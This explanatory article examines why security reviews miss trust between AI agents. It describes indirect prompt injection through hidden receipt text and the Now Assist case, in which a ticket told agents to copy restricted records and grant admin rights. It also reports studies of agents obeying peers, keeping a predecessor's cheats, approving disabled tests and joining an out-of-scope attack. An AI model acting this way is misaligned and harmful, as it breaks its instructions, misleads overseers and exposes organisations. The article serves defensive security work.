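# Ownership gaps in the security review of AI agent orchestration

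## Agents, orchestration and the division of security review

AI agent orchestration is the coordination of several AI agents on a shared task. An agent here is a large language model that runs in a loop, planning a step, acting through a tool such as a database query, and using the result to plan the next step. In an orchestrated system, one agent can pass work to another that may have access to data or money the first agent lacks. Security teams have long had ways to review the programming interfaces (APIs), servers and accounts that such a system uses. The rules for how one agent acts on another's request are newer, and often no reviewer is assigned to examine them. An ownership gap is a part of a system that affects security but that nobody is responsible for.

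Deliberately connected agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, drew on consultations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. Most of these organisations had several agents but had not built systems to connect them. The exceptions were coding tools, in which a lead agent gives subtasks to worker agents, and some customer-facing systems, in which a router agent passes a query to a specialist. The consultations covered only a selection of firms, and the framework describes a commercial product that already coordinates agents across departments.

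### An expenses assistant and a payments agent

Suppose a company lets its staff claim expenses through a chat assistant. An employee uploads a taxi receipt for £62. The expenses assistant reads the receipt, compares the claim with company policy and records it as claim 4127. It can read claims and receipts but cannot move money. A separate payments agent holds the credential for the company's payment system. The expenses assistant sends it a message asking it to pay £62 for claim 4127 and stating that a manager has approved the claim. The payments agent makes the transfer and reports back.

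The orchestration layer is the code, prompts and settings that determine which agent does what, with which context, tools and authority. Here it includes the routing rule that sends checked claims to the payments agent, the prompt that tells the payments agent to pay them, and the setting that gives that agent the payment tool. Google Cloud uses the term for whatever manages communication and data flow around an agent, including its memory and tools. When there are several agents, the layer also controls what passes between them.

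A handoff is the passing of a task, result or context from one agent to another. The message about claim 4127 and the payments agent's confirmation are both handoffs. Software makers sometimes use the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff transfers control of the conversation to a specialist agent. If a manager agent consults the specialist but keeps control of the reply, the specialist is an "agent as a tool" instead. The wider meaning suits security better because, under either arrangement, one agent's request can cause another agent to use its permissions.

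A delegation link is a one-way connection through which one agent can give work to another, whether designed or merely possible. Links are easy to create. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the company's toolkit presents each handoff to the model as a tool, with a name such as transfer_to_refund_agent. In Docker's agent software, the delegation tool becomes available automatically when a developer lists sub-agents in a settings file, according to Docker's *Transfer Task Tool*. A link can also arise without any such feature. Reid and colleagues count a shared file system among the channels through which one agent affects another. If the payments agent processes claims from a spreadsheet that the expenses assistant can edit, the assistant can give it work even if no diagram shows an arrow between them.

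Inter-agent trust is an agent's basis for accepting another agent's message as true or authorised. The payments agent might pay claim 4127 because the message came over the internal network, because a certificate identifies the sender as the expenses assistant, or because the text mentions a manager's approval. All three could be true even if no manager had approved the claim. The payments agent might instead look up the claim in an approvals database that the expenses assistant cannot edit, and pay only if the claim and the amount match.

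In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which determines whether policy and delegated authority allow it. They arrange authority in layers that run from the human user through the operating organisation, the orchestrating agent and its sub-agents to the tool, and they hold that every action should be traceable to something a human delegated. They do not treat the orchestrating agent as an inherently trusted decision-maker. A valid certificate on the expenses assistant's message therefore establishes who sent it, but not whether the payment should happen.

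### The confused deputy and indirect prompt injection

Suppose an employee has a £900 claim that nobody has approved, and types "approved by finance, please pay today" in the notes field. The expenses assistant repeats this in its handoff to the payments agent, which pays the claim. Nobody stole a password, and the payments agent had permission to make payments. Security engineers call such a component a confused deputy, which is one that uses its own or a user's authority to carry out a request that the requester was not entitled to make.

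The term "confused deputy" is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned that file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to it. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing records. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write.

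Hardy also worked out that the code for the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler permission over the directory. To notice this, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The same difficulty arises when a payments agent that could only draft payments receives permission to send them. Every existing link into that agent then carries more power, and the people who grant the permission may not know which links exist.

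*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The attack occurs when a user requests a target they are not permitted to access, (user, target) ∉ R, and the agent accesses it for them because the agent is permitted to, (agent, target) ∈ R. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salary and gets the figures from an agent with access to the personnel database.

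The test works well for salaries but is too coarse for expenses. The company set up the payments agent to operate the payment system, which no claimant may do, so payment of an approved claim meets the condition just as a false payment does. The two payments differ in whether this claim, for this amount, has been approved, and a list of who may use which system does not show this.

Language models make the problem worse because, as Reid and colleagues point out, developers do not generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction. The consequences can also be hard to spot afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems and email, and whose outputs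 other agents come to rely on. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

Someone outside the company can cause a false payment through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent treats them as part of its task. For example, a hotel receipt in PDF form might include a line in very pale type saying that finance has approved the claim and that the money should go to a particular account. The employee may never notice the line. The expenses assistant reads it with the rest of the document and restates it in a handoff. The payments agent then receives an ordinary request from the expenses assistant, with no trace of the PDF.

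For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend that reviewers keep separate graphs of who passed authority to whom and of where content came from. The authority graph shows nothing odd about the hotel payment, because a real employee made a claim and the usual agents handled it. Only the content graph shows that the instruction to pay came from a stranger's document.

Either fault can occur alone. The employee with the £900 claim needed no hidden text, and an injected instruction can mislead an agent that works without other agents. Researchers draw the boundary between the two faults differently. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy in terms of injected content ("The agent is authorized; the use is not intended"), whereas the salary example involves no injection. Surapani and colleagues class injection as a type of confused deputy, in which an agent acts on untrusted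 content with a user's authority. The classification matters in practice because a company that treats injection as a model-quality problem and permissions as an identity-management problem will send the two halves of one attack to different reviewers.

### Who reviews what

Organisations usually divide security review by what is being reviewed. Team names vary, and in a small firm one person may cover several areas, but the following division is typical.

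| Review | What it examines | Team that normally runs it |
|---|---|---|
| API | Endpoints, checks on input, authentication of callers, rate limits, data returned | Application or product security |
| Infrastructure and cloud | Networks, servers, storage, encryption, cloud settings | Cloud or platform security |
| Identity and access | Accounts, roles and credentials, and whether each has more permission than it needs | Identity and access management |
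| Model evaluation | Accuracy, harmful output, resistance to manipulation | Machine-learning team, sometimes with a separate testing team |
| Architecture | The design as a whole, for security flaws, before launch and after significant changes | Security architecture |

Each of these reviews covers part of the expenses system. An API reviewer can check that the payments agent's endpoint rejects malformed requests and unknown callers. A cloud reviewer can check the network around it. An identity reviewer can confirm that the payments agent's account can pay expense claims but cannot access payroll, and model evaluators can give the expenses assistant a few hundred test receipts and count its mistakes. None of these checks covers the rule that the payments agent pays what the expenses assistant sends. That rule consists of a prompt and a routing setting, and it takes effect only when both agents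 run together. An architecture review is the natural place to examine it, provided the design diagram shows two agents rather than a single box marked "AI service".

Official advice spans the same divisions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual authentication for calls between agents, segmentation of the environments where agents run, evaluation with and without other agents present, and threat modelling (systematically listing likely attacks). They also recommend strict boundaries and operational controls on handoffs between agents. Their guidance lists the handoff recommendation among the practices for developers and threat modelling among those for vendors and operators. A company that distributed the guidance by audience could easily give handoffs to one group and threat modelling to another.

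These developers tend to be machine-learning engineers or a product team, mostly for practical reasons. According to *DelegateGuard* (2026), delegation between agents provides modularity and specialisation and reduces latency and cost, which matter to the people responsible for how well and how cheaply a product runs. Engineers also have the skills to check whether a routing prompt sends the right claims to the right agent. They run the model on examples and adjust the wording, which few infrastructure teams do. Divisions between agents also tend to follow divisions in the product. In OpenAI's documentation, for example, a customer-support system has agents for order status, refunds and common questions.

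The tools reinforce the arrangement, since a developer who defines an agent can list its sub-agents in the same settings file. The person who improves the prompt can therefore add a delegation link in the same edit. That edit looks like a product change but also transfers authority, which *DelegateGuard* describes as less visible than the transfer of data. Sometimes the builder works for an outside supplier. Reid and colleagues describe suppliers who provide agents as a service, often with their own engineers working inside the customer's organisation to tailor them.

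### Four meanings of "owner"

People use the word "owner" for at least four responsibilities. The builder of a system writes its code and prompts and chooses which agents connect. The operator keeps it running, watches its logs, changes its settings and switches it off when it goes wrong. Whoever approves its security judges whether the design and its controls are good enough for use, and can refuse. Whoever accepts the remaining risk decides, on the organisation's behalf, to bear the losses that the controls will not prevent.

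Approval and acceptance are easy to confuse because both may end in a signature. A security architect can judge that a lookup in the approvals database will stop most false claims. Somebody with authority over the company's money and its obligations to auditors, such as the finance director, should use that judgement to help decide whether the company can tolerate the claims that get through.

Guidance that asks for an owner may mean any of these responsibilities. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour, which is closest to building and operating. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define risk ownership in their policies, which is closest to acceptance. Software documentation also uses the term in another sense. When OpenAI writes that a specialist agent should own the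 next response, it is describing only which agent produces the reply, and an agent cannot be accountable to an auditor.

The responsibilities need to be assigned before anything goes wrong, because an inquiry afterwards may not identify who was responsible. Reid and colleagues describe harms that emerge from many individually reasonable actions, with no single decisive step. They suggest assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owner, approval authority or control owner.

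In the expenses company, the product team wrote the routing rule and runs the service. A security architect approved the payments API two years earlier, when only an application operated by finance staff called it, and the finance director accepted the risk of that application. Nobody has approved the rule that lets the payments agent pay on the expenses assistant's instruction, or accepted its risk. The company's register of systems nevertheless lists the product manager as owner.

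## Why API and infrastructure reviews miss trust between agents

The unapproved £900 claim would pass every check the expenses company already has. When the payments agent calls the payment system, the system verifies the agent's credential. The agent's account has permission to pay expense claims, the connection is encrypted, and the network rules allow it. These checks cover only the last call in the chain. The employee's false note entered earlier, through a text field and then a handoff, and the call to the payment system contains no sign of it.

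Reviewers who test these controls will therefore find that they work. API, infrastructure and identity reviewers can each answer their questions by examining one component and whatever calls it. But whether a request is legitimate depends on who first wanted the money to move and whether that person was entitled to it. Establishing this requires tracing the request through both agents and everything they have read.

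Surapani and colleagues trace such a history in an example about invoices. A user asks an orchestrating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read access. One email contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrating agent passes this request to a finance agent without saying that the user granted only read access. The finance agent then calls a payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm that the finance agent made the call, but it cannot detect that an email led the orchestrating agent to exceed what the user had delegated, because the handoff between the agents omitted that limit.

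The Tymshare compiler failed in much the same way, but it was easier to review. It ran the same code every time, and the user had to name the billing file in an explicit command. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's decision to act depends on the wording of a prompt and can vary between runs. The agent's authority comes from several people, organisations and services at once, and the hostile request arrives as text in a document, an email or a tool's reply. An API tester normally sends calls to an interface and inspects the responses. The invoice example has no suspicious call to send, because the hostile text came through an inbox the orchestrating agent was supposed to read.

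*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes along chains of software, states the missing question precisely. Let C₀ be the set of operations that the originator of a request may cause, each written as a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource. At each handoff the set may stay the same or shrink, Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so no later agent can add to it. A confused deputy appears when a request causes an operation (o, r) that is not in C₀, on a target that the request named. If someone asks only to convert a file r, then C₀ = {(convert, r)}, and no later agent may write to the file based on that request. The definition allows a program's own housekeeping, such as recording the compiler's usage statistics, because the user did not choose where those went.

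The definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* fixes a weakness in the test from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, which treated proper and false expense payments alike because no claimant may operate the payment system. Under this definition, the claimant needs only the right to cause the particular payment, which exists for claim 4127 but not for the £900 claim. The payment system cannot apply the definition by itself because it receives only the final call, with the payments agent's credential attached, and has no copy of C₀.

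Reviews can also miss changes in permissions over time. Reid and colleagues note that in a long chain of delegation, a permission may change while the agents are still working. Checking permissions at the start of the task is therefore not enough, because a later change has to interrupt the agents. If a manager withdraws approval of a claim after the expenses assistant has forwarded it, the payments agent may still be acting on the old approval. Reid and colleagues also describe an agent that lacks a permission and launches a second agent that has it, which can happen only where the designers let agents create other agents. An identity reviewer who works from a list of accounts will miss the second agent if it is created after the review.

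### The Now Assist case

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist product adds AI agents for tasks such as reading and sorting support tickets. In 2025 AppOmni, which sells security products for business software, reported that its researcher Aaron Costello had used an ordinary support ticket to trigger actions with an administrator's privileges.

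Now Assist agents can call on one another even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. According to AppOmni, this depends on three conditions, all of which the default settings satisfied:

- The language model behind the agents has to support agent discovery, meaning the ability to find other agents. Both of the models that customers could select did so.
- The agents have to belong to the same team. ServiceNow's software put agents in one team automatically when a customer deployed them to the same channel, such as the standard chat assistant.
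- Each agent has to be "discoverable", and the software marked it so when the customer published it.

Two background components then connect the agents. One manages the flow of information and assigns tasks, and the other searches the team for the agent best suited to each task. A delegation link therefore appears as soon as somebody publishes two agents to the same channel, without anyone having to draw it on a diagram or approve it. AppOmni reports that most users, and even platform administrators, do not know these components exist.

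For his test, Costello published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read incident tickets to categorise them, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a low-privilege user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. As this user, he opened a ticket and used its description field to instruct any agent that read it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, and to find other agents to help if it could not do so alone.

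When the administrator later ran the categorising agent on the ticket, the agents carried out the instructions. The restricted text appeared in the low-privileged user's own ticket, where that user could read it. The table shows how the checks applied at each step, given the privileges AppOmni describes.

| Step | What the check establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens a ticket | This user may create tickets | Pass |
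| The administrator starts the categorising agent | This person may use the channel | Pass |
| The categorising agent reads the ticket | The administrator may read it | Pass |
| The categorising agent brings in the record agent | Both agents are discoverable and in one team | Pass, by default |
| The record agent reads the restricted ticket | The administrator may read it | Pass, though the ticket's author would fail |
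| The record agent updates the user's ticket | The administrator may change it | Pass |
| The user opens the ticket again | Its owner may read it | Pass |

The access rule on the restricted ticket worked throughout, and it stopped the low-privileged user from opening the ticket directly. The record agent could still open it because, unless a customer configures them otherwise, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they are reading. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was also switched on during the test. Only one row of the table concerns the relation between the agents, and its conditions are team membership and a discoverability setting. Neither condition tests whether categorising one ticket is a good reason to read another.

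Costello went further in other tests, using more elaborate instructions to get an agent to give a user the administrator role. Where the system could send email, he could also email the contents of records outside the system.

Costello reported this to ServiceNow, whose security staff confirmed that the behaviour was intended. The company then updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported the same reply and quoted Costello as saying that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow's position has some merit, because customers may want agents that can find help, software commonly acts with the rights of the person using it, and customers can change the settings. But security teams usually learn of a software flaw through a published notice and a patch, and a vendor may issue neither for behaviour it intends. Customers have to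 find the risk in their own configuration, and AppOmni's point about the background components suggests that many would not know where to look.

AppOmni has a commercial interest in the case because it sells AgentGuard, which monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, and its article promotes the product. Costello set up the environment himself, and neither account mentions an attack on a real customer. The attack works only if agents can run tools without a person confirming each action, and AppOmni gives no figure for how many customers allow this. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended, which is good evidence that the mechanism is real but does not show how many organisations are exposed.

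### How readily models act on a peer's request

If no check examines the reason for a request, any remaining protection comes from the receiving model's own judgement. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming and found that most of the proposed defences rely on model judgement.

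Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested that judgement in 18 models available by July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried three ways of making an agent install malicious software on a test machine. In the first, a user typed the instruction. In the second, the agent read it in a document, in tiny white text on a white background. In the third, one agent read the document and asked a second agent, which had command-line access, to run the command. The user's instruction worked on 17 models (94.4%), the document on 15 (83.3%) and the request from another agent on all 18. Llama 4 refused both the user and the document but ran the command for another agent. Whenever an attack through a document or another agent succeeded, the user still received a correct answer to the original question and had no reason to suspect anything.

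These percentages are the share of models on which the attack worked at least once. The researchers wrote six versions of the instruction and ran each up to three times, so a model had as many as 18 chances to fail. The most effective single version still had a success rate of 100% through a peer agent, compared with 77.8% for the most effective one in a document. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives older figures from this study, which are 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4% for the three routes. The request from a peer has the highest rate in both sets of figures, but the document succeeded more often than the user's instruction in the older set and less often in the current one.

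Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safeguards to other agents than to people, but their design does not quite establish this. The second agent's whole role was to execute what the first agent sent and return the output, and it received the bare command without the manipulative text that had surrounded it in the document. The researchers did not have a person send the same bare command to an agent in the same role. The models may therefore have complied because of the role they had been given, regardless of who sent the command. The distinction matters little for the expenses company, because its payments agent has the same kind of role.

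A smaller follow-up with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the command line with a tool meant only for checking whether a network address responds. The user and document routes still worked because the models passed the tool an extra command along with the address. The peer route failed with all three models because the receiving agent took only the address from the message. When the researchers switched to a file-search program that has an option to run other commands, the peer route worked again with all three. The peer route's success therefore depends on what the receiving agent's tools can do as well as on the agent's readiness to comply, and a reviewer cannot judge what a tool can do from its name.

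Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how one agent's trust in another affects what it discloses. One agent held sensitive information, such as the salaries of a project team. Another asked it for help with a task that needed only part of that information, such as the team's total cost. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and counted how often its answer went beyond what the task required. They ran 1,488 exchanges in 19 invented scenarios, with settings that included an ordinary company, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony. With a GPT model, the rate of excessive disclosure was 0.05 at the lowest level of trust, 0.34 at the middle level and 0.41 at the highest. With Llama-3-8B, a small model run locally, the rates were 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71.

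The method accounts for part of that rise. A higher trust score loosened the agent's rules on refusal and let it give more detail, so the researchers had partly built the effect in. The agents also had no tools, and an indiscreet answer about salaries is a different failure from a harmful action. The paper reports that trust improved task success as well, but its success rates for Llama-3-8B are the same three numbers as that model's disclosure rates, so this claim needs checking.

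Their comparison of orchestration frameworks bears more directly on security review. With DeepSeek as the model and trust at its lowest level, the disclosure rate was 0.12 in AgentScope, 0.26 in LangGraph and 0.38 in AutoGen. A machine-learning team that evaluated DeepSeek by itself would have missed this difference. Openly malicious requests also led to less disclosure (0.20) than urgent or out-of-scope ones (0.41), so a tester who tries only obvious attacks may get too favourable a result.

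#### Results from 2026

More recent models are better at resisting open pressure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) placed 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in small teams with a scripted teammate. Each model was scored only on tasks it could solve alone. When the teammate pressed for an unsafe shortcut, the flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted in at least 93% of tests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted in 75%.

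A false payment request, however, involves no pressure and looks like routine work. The flagship models did less well when the wrongdoing had already happened. In one coding task, the teammate switched off a faulty test and asked only for approval. Claude Opus 5.5 approved the change three times, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. In other tasks, the model took over a session in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. The flagship models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those the cheat was still in the final code. In many cases the model had pointed out the cheat and kept it anyway. Showing the new model what its predecessor had changed helped much more with edited test files, which survived in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17, than with code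 written to satisfy a faulty test, which survived in 16 of 24 instead of 22.

Wu and colleagues also describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, even though they had recognised that the attack was out of scope. METR, which evaluates AI systems, attributed their participation partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

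A handoff can also reword a harmful request, which may make the receiving model more likely to comply. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) compared 30 harmful requests with versions rewritten by a planning agent. Compliance rose from 8.9% to 27.8% for a Gemini model, from 17.8% to 25.6% for a Claude model and from 35.6% to 41.1% for a DeepSeek model, but fell from 43.3% to 41.1% for a GPT model. Simply rewording the requests without a planning agent raised compliance in all four. Another language model scored the answers and agreed with human judges in only 12 of 14 clear cases, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

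Newer models still follow instructions embedded in the material they work on, though how often they do so varies widely. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports a test, apparently on legal work, in which such attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. Instructions can also reach an agent through its stored memory. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found that all ten model services it tested would act on a casual request in memory that gave a reason but claimed no authority. The paper cautions that its rates depend on the wording and the system's settings. If two agents share a memory, one can use it to give the other work without sending it a message.

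Models also become less careful with a partner that has been reliable. In the repeated games in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), an Opus model checked its partner 4.9 times per game when they had no history, and 1.3 times when it remembered earlier games in which the partner had been reliable. For GPT-5.1, the number fell from 2.8 to 0.4. Checking a reliable partner less often makes sense, but an expenses assistant that has forwarded thousands of honest claims may still repeat an instruction hidden in the next receipt, and its good record is no evidence about that receipt. A test before launch, when the agents have no history, would also overstate how much they check each other later.

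These experiments measured how models and software behave, and none involved a security reviewer. Neither the experiments nor the accounts of Now Assist measured how often reviews in real organisations omit the question of why one agent should act on another's request. The argument that reviews tend to miss this question is based on what each review covers and on examples such as Now Assist. An organisation with a thorough architecture review may already ask it.

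### Whether ordinary authorisation would have been enough

Some security engineers would say these are all failures of ordinary authorisation. On this view, a company that gave each agent the least permission it needed and checked every call would not need to consider trust between agents separately.

*Delegation Without Trust* offers good support for this. It describes a broker, software between the agents and their tools that gives each agent a token covering only its own subtask and checks the token outside the model. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent could carry out all 8,100 actions in the environment with an ordinary shared credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker would stop the payment in the invoice example, because a token for reading invoices does not permit payment. It would also make a stolen token useless unless the thief could impersonate the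 agent that held it. Employees of VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, wrote the paper and tested the broker in a synthetic environment. The reasoning is still sound, and a company that passes one broad credential among its agents should fix that first.

The 1.5 actions that remain are the ones the agent's task requires. An attacker who wants one of those actions can still get it. Suppose the expenses company's broker issues a token for one £900 payment on one claim. The expenses assistant may send claims to the payments agent, the payments agent may pay them, and the token covers nothing else. Authority has narrowed at each step as it should, but the company still pays a claim that nobody approved.

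Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested this limit in a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. They ran 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three models. They also measured each defence separately. The table compares prompt instructions alone with the addition of role-based limits on tool access, and with the addition of signed messages that record their origin.

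| Route of attack | Prompt instructions only | With role-limited tools | With signed messages and origin records |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Tool outputs and documents | 43% | 34% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 31% | 2.8% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrating agent | 28% | 16% | 18% |

In the test, limiting tools by role stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role and reduced two of the four kinds of attack. It made no difference to attacks through messages between agents. A permission check can't catch an agent that misuses a tool within its role, because the agent breaks no permission rule.

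Paul and Nandy explain the drop to 2.8% by saying that injected text cannot forge a valid signature. But an expenses assistant that restates a hidden instruction in its own words will sign the message with its own genuine key. Any benefit in that case must come from the record of origin, and the study tested signatures and origin records only together. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and Paul and Nandy warn that attackers who adapt to the defences may succeed more often than the fixed set of attacks they tested.

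Ordinary authorisation could stop the £900 payment if the payment system checked each claim against the approvals database. That check would not catch a changed bank account. Suppose the receipt for the £62 taxi claim, which a manager did approve, contains a hidden line that gives a different account. The claim number and amount match the database, so the money goes to a stranger. To prevent this, somebody has to add the bank account to the comparison, and they will think of it only if they know that the account number in the handoff may have come from a document that an outsider wrote. The specification of the payment API does not contain that information.

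The salary example from Xu and colleagues is harder still. The agent that holds the data is allowed to read the salaries and to answer the project manager's agent, but it wrongly includes names and individual pay in a reply that needed only a total. Every call in that exchange is permitted, and there may be no database that records how much detail the task required.

In the Now Assist case, an API reviewer who asked whether the administrator could read both tickets would correctly have been told yes. A narrower rule could have prevented the copying by allowing the agents, for that task, only to read and categorise one ticket. Such a rule is a form of authorisation, so the objection is partly right. But before anyone can write the rule, somebody has to decide what categorising a ticket includes and which other agents may help with it. In the default configuration, ServiceNow's software had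 already determined which agents could help by putting both in the same team.

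## How the orchestration layer ends up without a security owner

The expenses company unintentionally left its routing rule without a security owner. A product engineer added the payments agent to the expenses assistant's list of sub-agents, tested the change with a few claims and released it. The company had no rule about who could connect two agents. Organisations can lose track of ownership in several ways like this, and each leaves evidence that a reviewer can look for.

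### New handoffs that do not start a review

Security reviews often start with a particular event. At the expenses company, a team that wants to publish an API endpoint has to ask application security for approval. A request for a new server or database goes to the cloud team, and the purchasing department sends a questionnaire to any new software vendor. In each case, another department can withhold something the team needs, such as a network address or a signed contract, until the review is done.

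Adding a handoff between two running agents requires nothing from other departments. The payments agent already had a server, a credential and an approved API when the engineer connected it to the expenses assistant, so no other department received a request, even though the connection let the assistant move money for the first time.

Delegation links can also multiply faster than the agents that security teams count. If every agent in a group can give work to every other, n agents have n(n − 1) possible links. Adding a sixth agent to a group of five raises the total from 20 to 30, so a company that reviews each new agent may record one event when ten links have appeared. Publishing an agent in Now Assist's default configuration can add links in this way.

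A reviewer can detect the problem by comparing the date of the newest delegation link with that of the last architecture review. If the link is newer, the review cannot have covered it. If the records of past reviews list endpoints, servers and vendors but not which agents may instruct which others, the company would probably have missed the link even if it had existed at the time.

Marshall Erwin, head of security at the cloud company Fastly, argues in the company's *The AI Speed Tax* (2026) that he has probably already failed if he is waiting for other teams to request his approval. He wants security staff to join the discussion before anyone decides on the architecture. This would help with handoffs only if somebody in the discussion recognised a handoff as an architectural decision, and an engineer who thinks of it as one line in a settings file has little reason to mention it.

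Some teams also avoid existing controls. In Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report*, 42% of respondents said that teams sometimes or frequently bypass security controls without approval when the controls slow down AI work. A company that requires a security review for every new handoff may therefore still miss some.

### Prompts and settings that change outside code review

Software teams usually have a second engineer review code changes before release. Changes to prompts and settings may not get this review, especially if the team makes them in a web console where they take effect immediately.

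Suppose the payments agent's prompt tells it to pay claims "that a manager has approved". A product manager notices that the agent rejects some valid claims because managers word their approvals differently, and changes the phrase to "that the expenses assistant has checked". Valid claims now go through and the complaints stop. But the agent can now pay claims without a manager's approval, even though no code has changed.

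A second reader might not have noticed, since that reader would probably be an engineer on the same team, checking whether the new wording sends claims to the right place. Automated tests could miss the change too, because they will pass with either wording if every test claim has a manager's approval. Fastly similarly argues in its report that the automated pipelines that test and release code won't catch architectural mistakes such as giving an agent excessive privileges, which take human judgement to spot during design. This is the company's opinion and not a survey result, but the payments prompt illustrates it well. In any case, 56% of organisations in Check Point's survey had no formal security testing process for generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc.

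A quick check is to ask who approved the last three changes to the receiving agent's prompt. If the team cannot name anyone, or cannot produce the earlier wording, prompts are probably changing without review. It also suggests unreviewed changes if the prompt the agent is using differs from the one in the code repository. Even a complete history with a second approver shows only that somebody read each change, and that person may not have been responsible for security.

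### Work that each team assigns to the other

A security engineer may regard the sentence that tells the payments agent which claims to pay as model behaviour, which the machine-learning team evaluates. A machine-learning engineer may regard who can move money as application security. Both views are reasonable. At the expenses company, the API reviewers could exclude prompts, assuming the model evaluation covers them, while the model evaluators exclude permissions, assuming the API review covers those. Both teams would have done their work properly, but neither would have examined the rule that connects the two agents.

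Comparing the scope statements of the two reviews will reveal this. Another sign is a fault report that teams keep passing back and forth. If an auditor reported the unapproved £900 payment, security staff might classify it as prompt injection and send it to the machine-learning team, which might send it back as a missing permission check.

Some evidence suggests that one team often builds an AI system while another protects it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that researches cloud and AI security, based *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025) on a survey commissioned by Google. Security teams led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations, according to the Alliance's announcement of the results, *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). Deployment was more widely shared, with dedicated AI teams, IT departments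 and cross-functional groups all taking part, according to Help Net Security's news report on the survey, *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*.

This kind of division does not necessarily create a gap, and Help Net Security also reports that security teams now join design discussions earlier. However, 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top security concern, while only 12% named compromise of a model's integrity. A security team with those priorities may check what data an agent can read but not why it acts on another agent's request.

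Differences in vocabulary can hide the gap in ownership. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports another Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 63% of respondents agreed that different teams described AI agents inconsistently. Suppose the expenses company's product team uses "agent" for the whole expenses service, while its identity team uses it for a single account. The two teams could agree that the machine learning team "owns the agents" but have different ideas about who owns the routing rule.

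### Prototypes that become products

An engineer who builds a demonstration can reasonably skip a security review, because the receipts are invented and the payment system is a test copy. The quickest way to build it is to have the payments agent pay whatever the expenses assistant sends. The finance department likes the result and asks to try it with ten employees, then with the whole company. At some point the engineer replaces the test payment system with the real one, but the payments agent still pays whatever it is sent, because nobody changes a rule that works.

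Like Hardy's compiler, the routing rule became unsafe because of a new permission, in this case access to real money. A reviewer who looks only for changes to the rule itself will find none.

*AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), from IANS, a firm that advises security leaders, reports that organisations deployed AI first and that their security teams are now writing policies and adding controls for tools already in use. According to IANS, 66% of organisations have a dedicated AI policy. Such a policy may require a review of new systems without assigning anyone to review existing ones.

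IANS faculty member Jeff Brown says the most common governance gap they see is the lack of a defined risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to bear. Without one, the finance director has little basis for accepting or refusing the risk of a prototype that has gone live.

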